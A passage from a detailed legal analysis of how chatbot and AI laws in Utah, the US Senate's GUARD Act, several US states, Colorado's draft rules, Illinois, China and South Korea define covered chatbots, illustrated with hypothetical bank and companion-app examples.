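- refrain from selling or sharing what users type, and from selling or sharing their identifiable health information except in a few cases, such as a request from a health care provider to which the user consents;
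- label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose who is behind it;
- refrain from using what users type to choose or tailor advertisements, other than advertisements for the chatbot itself.

The Division of Consumer Protection and the courts can each fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. A supplier that disobeys an order faces up to $5,000 for each further violation. A court can also make the supplier give up money it received through the violation.

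The law also gives suppliers a defence, but only against charges of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing rules. To use it, a supplier must file a written safety policy with the Division of Professional Licensing and follow it. The policy must describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot "poses no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed therapist. The maker of the 200 recordings could meet that standard by having a therapist listen to them all, whereas the supplier of a generative chatbot has to estimate the risk from a sample of conversations.

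### The GUARD Act before and after committee

Six senators led by Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), known as the GUARD Act or S. 3062, on 28 October 2025. The bill would ban minors from using AI companions, require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and punish companies whose chatbots draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide. Hawley then proposed replacing the entire text with the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

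| Clause | October 2025 text | 2026 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an "artificial intelligence chatbot" | "new expressive content", or responses "not fully predetermined by the developer or operator" | Responses that are "not fully predetermined" |
| Input, and how the output relates to it | Input is "open-ended"; output is "adaptive or context-responsive" | Same |
| Narrow-purpose exclusion | Replies are only "contextualized", and the software can't go beyond a narrow purpose | Same |
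| "AI companion" | Gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is designed to encourage simulated friendship, therapy, or other personal or emotional interaction | Simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", and also shows lasting affection, takes part in emotional disclosures, or keeps up a persona |
| User accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
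| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Maximum civil penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Maximum criminal fine | $100,000 per offence | $250,000 per offence |

The committee's substitute sets higher fines than the October version but defines the crimes more narrowly. Under the October version, a company could commit an offence by designing a chatbot while recklessly ignoring the risk that it would solicit minors. The substitute applies only to companies that make a chatbot publicly available, and they must know, or recklessly disregard, that it actually does what the bill prohibits. In both versions, the crimes depend on the same definition of a chatbot. A company that automatically sent a fixed, stored message urging teenagers to hurt themselves would fall outside this particular offence because it had predetermined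 every word.

### "Not fully predetermined"

In October, the senators specified that the response had to be predetermined by the developer or operator. The substitute does not say who must predetermine it. This omission might help a company whose chatbot shows only articles by outside publishers, because every response was predetermined, even if not by the company.

It also allows a more ambitious argument. Suppose the bank runs its language model at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels. The model and the customer's message then completely determine the reply, so the bank might argue that every response is "fully predetermined", although nobody wrote it or has ever read it. The argument should fail because any language model's reply follows from its weights, prompt, arithmetic and random seed, so on the bank's reading the definition would exclude nearly all the chatbots the senators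 wanted to regulate. Still, the argument was harder to make when the definition required somebody to have predetermined the response.

The word "fully" makes it harder for the company to argue that its chatbot falls outside the definition. If the bank's chatbot sends a stored paragraph and adds one sentence that it generates, the response as a whole isn't fully predetermined.

Whether the bill covers the trained classifier depends on what "response" means, because employees fixed the text of each reply but didn't decide which customer would get it. The word might mean the text or the act of answering a particular message with it. The ordinary meaning favours the text, which puts the classifier outside the bill. If "response" means the act, a customer who reports fraud and gets the paragraph about delivery times has received a response that nobody predetermined.

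Unlike Utah's legislators, the senators didn't require that anyone train the software on data. The definition begins with "any interactive computer service or software application", so a program that builds new sentences from handwritten rules could be an "artificial intelligence chatbot" as well. The four approaches to the bank's problem, and the medical expert system, therefore come out as follows:

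| System | EU "AI system" | Utah "generative artificial intelligence" | GUARD Act "artificial intelligence chatbot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu with stored replies | No | No | No |
| Keyword rules with stored replies | Probably not | No | No |
| Trained classifier with stored replies | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Expert system that takes typed symptoms and composes advice | Yes, in most cases | No, because nobody trained it on data | Possibly, unless the exclusion applies |
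| Language model that writes its own replies | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the exclusion applies |

### An exclusion with two conditions

The narrow-purpose exclusion is the same in both versions of the bill. It exempts software whose responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and that can't respond "on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose". The senators joined the two conditions with "and", so software must meet both to be exempt.

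The bill doesn't define "contextualized replies", and the phrase is hard to interpret. A chatbot is covered only if its output is "adaptive or context-responsive". If a contextualized reply is one that responds to its context, every covered chatbot gives them, and the condition has no effect. If it means a reply confined to the business at hand, such as an order or an account, it nearly repeats the other condition. Courts generally try to give each phrase in a statute some effect, but the bill offers little guidance on this one.

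The other condition is clearer but hard to meet. Suppose the bank instructs its language model to discuss only cards, payments and accounts, and a customer asks for a pasta recipe. The chatbot will usually decline, but the underlying model has learned about pasta, so a persistent customer may eventually get the recipe. The senators wrote "unable to respond", which suggests that an instruction isn't enough. On that reading, very few chatbots built on general-purpose language models would qualify.

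A more lenient court might ask what the chatbot does in normal use. That reading has some merit, because customer-service chatbots are the obvious products for such an exclusion to protect, and many companies now build theirs on general-purpose models. A bank that relied on that reading would risk up to $250,000 for each violation.

If the exclusion didn't apply, the bank's chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation, and at regular intervals after that, that it does not provide financial services, which would be a strange disclosure for a bank to make.

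### The objection from search and customer service

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, objected that the October definitions were vague enough to cover Google's search summaries, research tools such as Perplexity, and customer-service chatbots. In a later post, shortly before the committee vote, EFF argued that a definition based on responses that aren't fully pre-written "sweeps in the basic functionality of all AI-powered tools".

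EFF is right that the definition covers search engines that write summaries, because they produce new text in answer to open-ended questions. The exclusion doesn't apply to them, because people use search engines to ask about any subject. Both points also apply to Perplexity.

EFF's case on customer service is weaker, because neither post discusses the exclusion. A service chatbot that selects stored replies isn't covered even without the exclusion, and even if a trained classifier selects them, so "all AI-powered tools" is an exaggeration. A generative chatbot is covered unless it meets both of the exclusion's conditions. EFF's practical point, that a cautious company would assume its chatbot was covered, still holds because those conditions are so uncertain.

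EFF also warned that a teenager trying to return a product could be "kicked out" of a customer-service chat. The October text would have made the teenager create an account and prove their age, but it banned minors only from AI companions. EFF argued that the definition of a companion was also loose, so a service chatbot that writes "I'm sorry you're having this problem" might count as facilitating interpersonal interaction. A company facing fines of $100,000 might then block minors to be safe. This seems plausible for the October text, but EFF overstated the threat from the states when it said every state attorney general could enforce the fines. The bill lets states sue only for injunctions.

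The committee's substitute deals with much of this. EFF acknowledged on 8 May 2026 that the new text focuses more narrowly on companions and addresses some of EFF's broadest concerns. A search engine that writes summaries still meets the definition of a chatbot, so the company running it would have to make the disclosures and could commit the criminal offences, but users wouldn't need accounts or age checks.

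EFF still worries that a customer-service chatbot could count as a companion if it shows sympathy, and the bill's wording gives some grounds for this. "Sustained" may modify only "interpersonal relationship" in the phrase "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", in which case one emotional exchange could be enough. A customer who writes that they are panicking about Friday's flight has made an emotional disclosure, and a chatbot that responds warmly has arguably taken part in it. But the chatbot must also simulate an emotional interaction, and it is a stretch to say that a polite apology does so. The narrow-purpose exclusion must also be considered first, because software that isn't a chatbot under the bill can't be a companion.

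The GUARD Act is still a bill. The committee reported its version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), on 11 May 2026, with 19 cosponsors from both parties. The legislation tracker BillSponsor lists the bill's placement on the Senate's calendar that day as its latest action. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If enacted, it would take effect 180 days later and leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well.

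### The states that borrowed the words

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) sorted the bills they had seen by February according to how each defined a chatbot. They found the GUARD Act's combination of non-predetermined output and open-ended input in bills from Alabama (HB 324), Iowa (HSB 611 and SSB 3011), Missouri (HB 2032), Oklahoma (SB 1521) and Virginia (SB 796). Mental health bills from Pennsylvania (HB 2100) and Louisiana (SB 5) repeated Utah's exemptions for scripted output and for tools that direct people to a therapist.

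Iowa's bill became law on 2 May 2026 without the phrase. AI Law Wiki (2026) traces the enacted version, SF 2417, back to SSB 3011. The final text, the Iowa Legislature's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers services whose primary purpose is to simulate human conversation, regardless of who or what writes the replies.

Iowa's legislators also avoided both difficulties in the GUARD Act's exclusion. They exempted software "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic", so the bank would have to show what it designed its chatbot to do, rather than what the model cannot do. A separate exemption covers tools that businesses market mainly for helping customers obtain goods or services. A company needs to meet only one of the listed exemptions. The law applies from 1 July 2027.

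None of the other four states (Alabama, Missouri, Oklahoma and Virginia) appears to have enacted the formula by mid-2026. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, list 11 states with consumer chatbot laws as of June, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the same 11, which include none of the four. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Oklahoma's SB 1521 had passed one chamber and cleared a committee in the other.

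Those lists don't show what happened in Pennsylvania and Louisiana. Neither state appears on them, but neither does Utah, whose mental health law had been in force for a year, so the lists evidently leave out laws of that kind.

No court or agency appears to have published an interpretation of "scripted" or "predetermined" in any of these texts. In Utah, the Division of Consumer Protection will probably have to take a position first, because it enforces the mental health law. If Congress passed the GUARD Act, the US attorney general could issue regulations to carry out its rules on accounts, age checks and disclosure. Those regulations could explain what a contextualized reply is, but the substitute bars the attorney general from imposing any requirement that the Act doesn't expressly authorise.

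## Which chatbot laws ignore how the reply is produced?

Some legislators regulate a chatbot for what it does, such as posing as a human or keeping up a friendship with the user, regardless of how its replies are produced. California took this approach in 2018 with a law on bots that conceal that they are bots. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user. But the newer laws generally cover only "artificial intelligence", which can exclude a scripted chatbot that otherwise fits the law's description.

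### An account that pretends to be a person

California's Senate Bill 1001 (2018) defines a bot as an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". It bans using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so sell them something or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

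Suppose a shop gives a menu-driven chatbot the name Emma and a photograph of a smiling woman, and Emma falsely tells every visitor that only two coats are left. The shop breaks the law if it intends customers to trust Emma as a person and buy a coat, even though an employee wrote every line. The shop's lawyer could argue that a line written by an employee is "the result of a person". But the lawyer would be confusing writing a message with sending it, and the argument would exempt many of the simple bots that were common in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

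The California law and the European Union's notice duty therefore cover different cases. Emma falls outside the EU duty because a menu isn't an AI system. A bank that forgets to label its language model breaches the EU duty but not the California law, which applies only where there is intent to deceive.

### Relationship, behaviour or conversation

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the twelve state laws on companion chatbots. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help.

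Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship. California's SB 243, the model for many later bills, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The word "capable" makes this definition broad. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, warns that definitions based on capability may cover general-purpose assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps, even if companionship isn't their main function. A person who talks to a general assistant every night about a divorce is using it as a companion, even if its developer didn't intend that use.

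New York's law defines an "AI companion" by its behaviour. The system must simulate a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. A general assistant that remembers a user's divorce but never raises it first would fall outside this definition, though California's might include it.

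Washington's HB 2225 is harder to classify. Gluck and Fryc grouped it with New York's law in February, when it was still a bill, but Tobey and colleagues grouped the enacted law with those that depend on human-like features and a lasting relationship. Washington also went further than the other states on disclosure by requiring providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states require this only for minors.

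The broadest laws don't require a relationship between the chatbot and the user. Colorado's bill covered an AI system, open to the public, that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through textual, visual, or aural communications". Tobey and colleagues find similar language in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. The law firm ZwillGen agrees about the other four states but groups Connecticut with California. Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). These laws cover the bank's language model from its first sentence about a late card, unless an exclusion applies.

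The laws' focus on relationships reflects the lawsuits of the time. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 13 cases, mostly brought by parents whose children had harmed or tried to harm themselves after using AI chatbots. The parents complained of emotional dependence and missing safeguards. Both problems could also arise with a companion chatbot that uses only scripted replies, which raises the question of whether the laws would cover one.

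### The condition inside "artificial intelligence"

A hypothetical app called Robin has 5,000 stored messages. It saves a user's name, job and recent troubles, inserts them into templates by fixed rules, and sends a message every evening, such as "How did it go with your sister?" It raises emotional subjects unprompted, and some users will grow attached to it.

Robin still probably falls outside SB 243. The California law defines artificial intelligence as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", nearly the same wording as the EU's AI Act. The European Commission doesn't count the automatic execution of human rules as inference. Californian courts needn't follow the Commission, but they would have trouble finding any inference in a program that copies a user's mention of a sister into a template.

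If the company replaces Robin's rules with a trained classifier that picks from the same 5,000 messages, Robin becomes artificial intelligence and SB 243 probably applies, though the user might not notice any change. New York's definition seems to lead to the same result. It lists artificial intelligence and generative artificial intelligence as separate alternatives, which suggests that it can cover a companion that doesn't write its own messages.

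A few bills avoid this problem by leaving the term out. Gluck and Fryc describe Vermont's H. 783 as covering any algorithmic or automated system that simulates conversation or interpersonal interaction, and they group it with Vermont's H. 784, Arizona's HB 2737 and Massachusetts's S 264. They note that this approach may cover older customer-service tools and scripted decision trees. It would clearly cover Robin and might cover the bank's card menu, though choosing "Not arrived" from a list is not much like conversation. None of the four bills is among the twelve companion laws, all of which refer to AI.

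How a reply is produced can also affect how hard a duty is to meet. Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut's legislators prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Robin's maker can delete dangerous messages before release, but a company that uses a language model can't, and after several years of publicised failures it would struggle to argue that a harmful reply was unforeseeable. If read strictly, the law could keep most generative companions away from Connecticut's minors, while a companion that chooses among stored messages could remain available.

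### Customer service, games and speakers

According to Tobey and colleagues, every law except Hawaii's exempts business uses or other narrow functions. Gluck and Fryc had earlier listed Hawaii's bill, SB 3001, among those with extensive exclusions, so the state's legislators seem to have changed their minds.

California's customer-service exclusion covers a bot "used only for customer service" or for certain other business purposes, and New York's uses the word "solely". A menu of card questions hardly needs this exclusion, but the bank's language model does, because it can also discuss loneliness at length and so might meet California's capability test. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a support chatbot may also answer general questions, and that many bills don't specify whether its primary purpose determines if it is covered. If a customer gets a pasta recipe from the bank's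 chatbot, the bank is still using it only for customer service but the customer isn't, so the outcome depends on whose use counts.

California's exclusion for video games is stricter. The chatbot must be a feature of the game, limit its replies to the game, and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A blacksmith in a fantasy game with 40 stored lines about swords easily qualifies. If a language model writes the lines, the studio has the same problem as the bank under the GUARD Act's "unable to respond", so California's wording favours scripted systems without mentioning them. Colorado exempts a game chatbot that "does not maintain dialogue on topics unrelated to the video game", which is easier to satisfy because a company can point to what its chatbot does in practice.

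The states also differ on voice-activated devices. California exempts a stand-alone speaker only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to provoke an emotional response. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263*, as introduced, exempted voice assistants for consumer devices without any such condition. A speaker that runs on a language model can hold the same intimate conversation as a companion app, but the introduced text would have covered the app and exempted the speaker.

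### Colorado's draft rules

As the bill advanced, Colorado's legislators expanded its list of exclusions from six to at least twelve. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 29 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law didn't require regulations, but the Colorado Attorney General's office wanted to make companies' obligations clear, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. On 11 August, the office filed a draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which also covers a separate law on automated decisions.

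Under Rule 2, a chatbot is "accessible to the general public" even if people must register or pay for it, so putting the bank's chatbot behind a customer login wouldn't exempt it. The term doesn't cover tools that only employees can reach through a restricted system.

Rule 8 explains the exclusions. One of them covers output "relating to a narrow and discrete topic", a phrase the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) had asked the department to clarify in July. The department proposes to consider whether the output came from completing a "bounded task", and its examples include answering a billing question and scheduling an appointment. It expressly includes menu-based, button-based and rule-based chatbots, but only if they cannot:

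- generate output related to sexually explicit conduct or depictions;
- engage in a dialogue about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The exemption suggests that the department thinks the term "artificial intelligence" can cover a menu, which would otherwise need no exemption. The two conditions make sense only if some scripted chatbots remain covered, so the department was probably not just reassuring businesses, as Utah's legislators may have been when they exempted scripted meditations. A counselling app whose menus lead a user through stored messages about suicidal thoughts would lose the exemption, even if a psychiatrist wrote them all.

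The wording has two awkward effects. A keyword chatbot that answers the word "suicide" with a hotline number has arguably entered a dialogue on the subject, so a bank might delete that useful reply to keep its exemption. The conditions also refer to "these chatbots", meaning the menu-based and rule-based ones. Read literally, they don't apply to a language model that completes bounded tasks, although it is far more likely to produce the prohibited output. The department almost certainly didn't intend that, and it could apply the same conditions to every chatbot by changing a few words.

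For business tools, the department would consider whether any consumer can use the chatbot, whether the company markets it mainly to businesses, and whether it is designed for specific business functions. In a game, the chatbot mustn't be the main or only component, which should stop a company from calling its companion app a game.

Two further exclusions concern whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship" or to encourage emotional dependence. Signs that it is designed to simulate companionship include a name, avatar or fictional backstory, memory of past conversations, and a tendency to flatter and validate the user. Robin has several of these features.

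Applied to the examples, the laws give roughly these results:

| System | California's 2018 law, if it hides its identity to deceive buyers | California SB 243 | Colorado, with the August draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank menu with stored replies | Covered | Not covered | Exempt |
| Bank's language model | Covered | Probably exempt as customer service | Exempt if it keeps to bounded tasks |
| Robin, run by fixed rules | Covered | Probably not covered | Uncertain |
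| Robin, run by a trained classifier | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Companion that writes its own replies | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The department published an interim draft that renumbered some rules on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that groups from technology, banking and other industries urged the Attorney General to revisit the proposals. They complained about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply. The privacy organisation EPIC, with two consumer and children's groups, pressed for stronger rules.

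In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months, or a grace period. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw also wanted confirmation that the rules on automated decisions exclude tools applying "deterministic, pre-set human criteria", because they "exercise no discretion of their own". This is the argument for exempting scripted systems, applied to the half of the rules that doesn't concern chatbots. It is weaker there, because a rejected applicant loses the flat whether the decision came from a fixed credit-score cutoff or a learned model.

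The hearing did not settle any of this. Crenshaw did not expect final rules until shortly before 1 January, and none appear to have been published by early December.

### Who drafted the exclusions?

*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation, reported in September that technology companies were trying to write chatbot safety rules that would exempt some of their key products.

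Similar wording recurs from state to state. Colorado's original six exclusions covered developer tools, features within other software, narrow topics, commercial tools, voice assistants and internal use. Gluck and Fryc found the same kinds of exclusion in bills from Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined another shared feature, the clauses on when a company must treat a user as a child. Hawaii's clause required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Colorado's bill, as introduced, had nearly the same phrase. Some safety advocates told Transformer that such clauses would let companies ignore users who were probably children but hadn't said so. The industry wasn't united behind the clauses either. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, criticised them on different grounds.

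Google sells voice-activated speakers and builds generative features into search and email, so it would benefit more than most companies from exclusions for voice assistants and for features within other software. That gives Google a motive but doesn't prove that it wrote any particular clause. Legislators can also change a shared text, as they did in Colorado when they replaced the "reasonable certainty" standard with a duty to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages.

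An exclusion for embedded features is also hard to justify by the harm these laws address, because a teenager can confide in a chatbot inside a photo app as easily as in a standalone one. The exclusion is also unrelated to whether the output is predetermined, since the embedded chatbot may run on the same language model as a companion chatbot that the law covers.

### Regulating therapy instead of chatbots

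Illinois House Bill 1806, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law doesn't define a chatbot. MLex describes it as a ban on unlicensed AI-driven therapy chatbots, but the word "including" makes it wider than that. A company that sells a fully scripted program as a treatment for depression also offers therapy without a licensed professional.

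The law separately limits how therapists use AI. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. These limits do depend on the definition of artificial intelligence, so the law could treat a therapist's scripted questionnaire differently from a language model.

Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A recorded meditation is exempt if its maker presents it as self-help, but not if the maker sells the same recording as a treatment for anxiety. Utah exempts recorded meditations because their output is scripted.

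The hard cases under this approach are about whether a service counts as therapy. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, and "improve" could cover much ordinary encouragement. A general assistant that talks a user through a panic attack may meet this definition, even though its developer has never mentioned therapy. Gluck and Fryc found bills that follow the Illinois model in Rhode Island, South Dakota, Vermont and West Virginia.

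## How do China, South Korea and international standards define generative AI?

China and South Korea define generative AI by its output, which can be text, images, sound, video or other content. Under South Korea's definition, the system must also produce this content by imitating data. Neither definition depends on whether the output varies from run to run or could have been foreseen. A text chatbot that gives stored replies falls outside both definitions, but older Chinese rules can apply if a synthetic voice reads the replies aloud. International standards are voluntary. Those of the OECD and ISO/IEC define AI systems in general, which include some chatbots with stored replies.

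### China: the ability to generate

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. In the English translation hosted by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, Article 22 defines generative AI technology as "models and relevant technologies that have the ability to generate content", such as text, images, audio or video.

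Such a short definition depends heavily on how "generate" is read. A mail-merge program, which copies names and addresses into a form letter, also produces text. The word "models" probably excludes it, and the duties in the Measures support that reading. Providers must use training data from lawful sources and check the quality of any manual labelling. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must take steps such as retraining the model. The bank's decision tree has no training data, and an employee would correct a bad reply by deleting it. The trained classifier has training data, but it can only choose among replies that employees wrote, so it doesn't generate content either.

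Under Article 2, the Measures apply only to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. A bank that gives a language model only to its own staff is exempt. The same article probably exempts a bank that uses a language model only to pick a stored reply, as Lajčinová and colleagues did in their experiment. The model can generate text, but customers never receive any text it generated.

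The official explanation of the Measures, republished by the Fushun government as *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as the problems that prompted the Measures, but not unpredictability. Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers" of the content, so a company is responsible for text its model generates much as it would be for text an employee wrote.

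Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In January and February 2026, 48 new generative services and 46 applications or functions completed the procedures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

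### A stored reply in a synthetic voice

China issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Provisions define "deep synthesis" as the use of technologies "such as deep learning and virtual reality" to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes with generative algorithms. The examples in Article 23 include question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech, face swapping, image restoration and 3D reconstruction. Most of these techniques were in use long before language models could hold a conversation, and some only alter content that a person made.

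Suppose the bank offers its decision tree by telephone. A caller presses 1 for cards and 2 for "not arrived", and a synthetic voice reads the paragraph about delivery times. An employee wrote every word, but text-to-speech is on the list, so the audio is probably deep synthesis. If an actor had recorded all 27 replies, the rules wouldn't apply. The rules may not cover the oldest text-to-speech programs, which join fragments of recorded speech, because it isn't clear how far "such as deep learning" extends.

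Providers must put an unobtrusive mark in deep synthesis content. Article 17 also requires them to add a conspicuous label to the output of certain services, including voice synthesis and "smart dialogue" that imitates a real person, if it might confuse or mislead the public. A voice that callers could mistake for an employee's would need the label, but an obviously robotic one might not.

The typed version of the same chatbot seems to fall outside these rules, since it neither generates nor edits text. But customer service has no general exemption. The authorities' June 2023 list of 41 registered providers included the customer-service algorithm of Meituan, a delivery company, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023).

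A third set of rules, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists five types, including retrieval and filtering algorithms. A classifier that finds the right stored reply could be described as a retrieval and filtering algorithm. This would change little for the bank, because the main duties concern matters like personalised feeds and unfair price differences, and only services that could influence public opinion need to register.

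### China's rules on companions

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on "human-like interactive services" on 27 December 2025. The draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered AI services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication styles and interact emotionally with people. That description might have included a customer-service chatbot that apologised warmly for a late card. EFF raised the same concern about the breadth of the GUARD Act in the United States.

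The regulator and four other government bodies removed most of this problem in the final rules, issued on 10 April 2026 and effective from 15 July. The rules now require the emotional interaction to be continuous. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, shows that Article 2 also excludes customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve continuous emotional interaction. The bank's language model is therefore exempt in normal use. This exclusion depends on what the service involves, whereas the GUARD Act's "unable to respond" wording depends on everything the model could be made to do.

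The final rules apply to services that use "artificial intelligence technology" but don't define the term, so it is unclear whether they cover Robin, the hypothetical companion app with 5,000 stored messages. If a trained classifier picks the messages, they very probably do. If fixed rules pick them, the text supports either reading. Several of the prohibitions in Article 8 concern "generating" harmful content, which Robin doesn't do. Others forbid fostering emotional dependence and manipulating users into unreasonable decisions, and a company could do either with human-written messages. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) also finds that the rules' concepts need refinement, and proposes combining a general definition with a list of examples.

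A company covered by the rules must tell users they are dealing with AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. It can't offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that these duties add to the earlier rules, so a company offering a generative companion must comply with several sets at once. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health.

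### South Korea: imitating data

South Korea's general law on AI, often called the AI Basic Act, has a definition for each of three terms. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the first two:

- Artificial intelligence means reproducing human mental abilities electronically, among them learning, judgment and the "understanding of language".
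- An AI system is an AI-based system that "infers results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions" for a given objective, with varying autonomy and adaptability.

The third is generative AI, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes as AI systems that create text, sounds, images, videos or other outputs by imitating the structure and characteristics of input data. "Input data" must mean the data from which the system learned, not the customer's message, because a chatbot that imitated the customer's question would be useless.

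The imitation condition makes South Korea's definition narrower than China's in one respect. A program that composes new sentences from grammar rules written by a linguist arguably has the "ability to generate content", though whether it is a "model" is debatable. But it doesn't imitate any data, so it would not be generative AI in South Korea. A language model would be, even at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels, because its output still follows patterns from its training data.

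The telephone example is also hard to classify here, because a modern synthetic voice imitates recordings of human speech and produces sound. The voice could therefore be generative AI even though the words are not.

The first definition is so broad that a keyword chatbot might count as imitating "understanding of language". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the US think tank ITIF, urged the National Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system to those that create new problems for governance. The breadth matters less for chatbots than this criticism suggests, because the notice and labelling duties apply to narrower categories.

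### Notices, labels and a delay in fines

A company must tell users in advance if its product or service runs on generative AI or "high-impact" AI, and must label the output of generative AI as AI-generated. It must also make clear to users when realistic sound, images or video are artificial. High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, including loan assessments, medical devices and hiring.

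The bank's trained classifier probably counts as an AI system in South Korea, but it answers questions about cards without generating anything or deciding anyone's rights. The bank therefore doesn't have to give customers a notice there, though it probably does in the European Union. If the bank used a similar classifier to help decide loan applications, that use would make the notice mandatory, even though the classifier generates no text.

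Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, criticises the legislators for directing these notices to "users" rather than to everyone a system affects. Park argues that the Ministry of Science and ICT's regulations made the confusion worse by treating some businesses that deploy AI as users in need of protection.

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the ministry issued guidelines the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation or suspend a service, and fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,000). But it promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so companies have mostly received guidance to date.

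The plan was already controversial in November 2025. Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives feared that it would hurt competitiveness (Lee, 2025, *S. Korea*). Park reports that the presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments, so the law may change before the first fines.

### The OECD and ISO/IEC

South Korea's definition of an AI system resembles the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, which listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The OECD added "content" in 2023 to make clear that generative systems were included, and the European Union based its own definition on the revised text. South Korea's list of outputs doesn't include "content", but the list only gives examples, and a separate definition covers generative AI.

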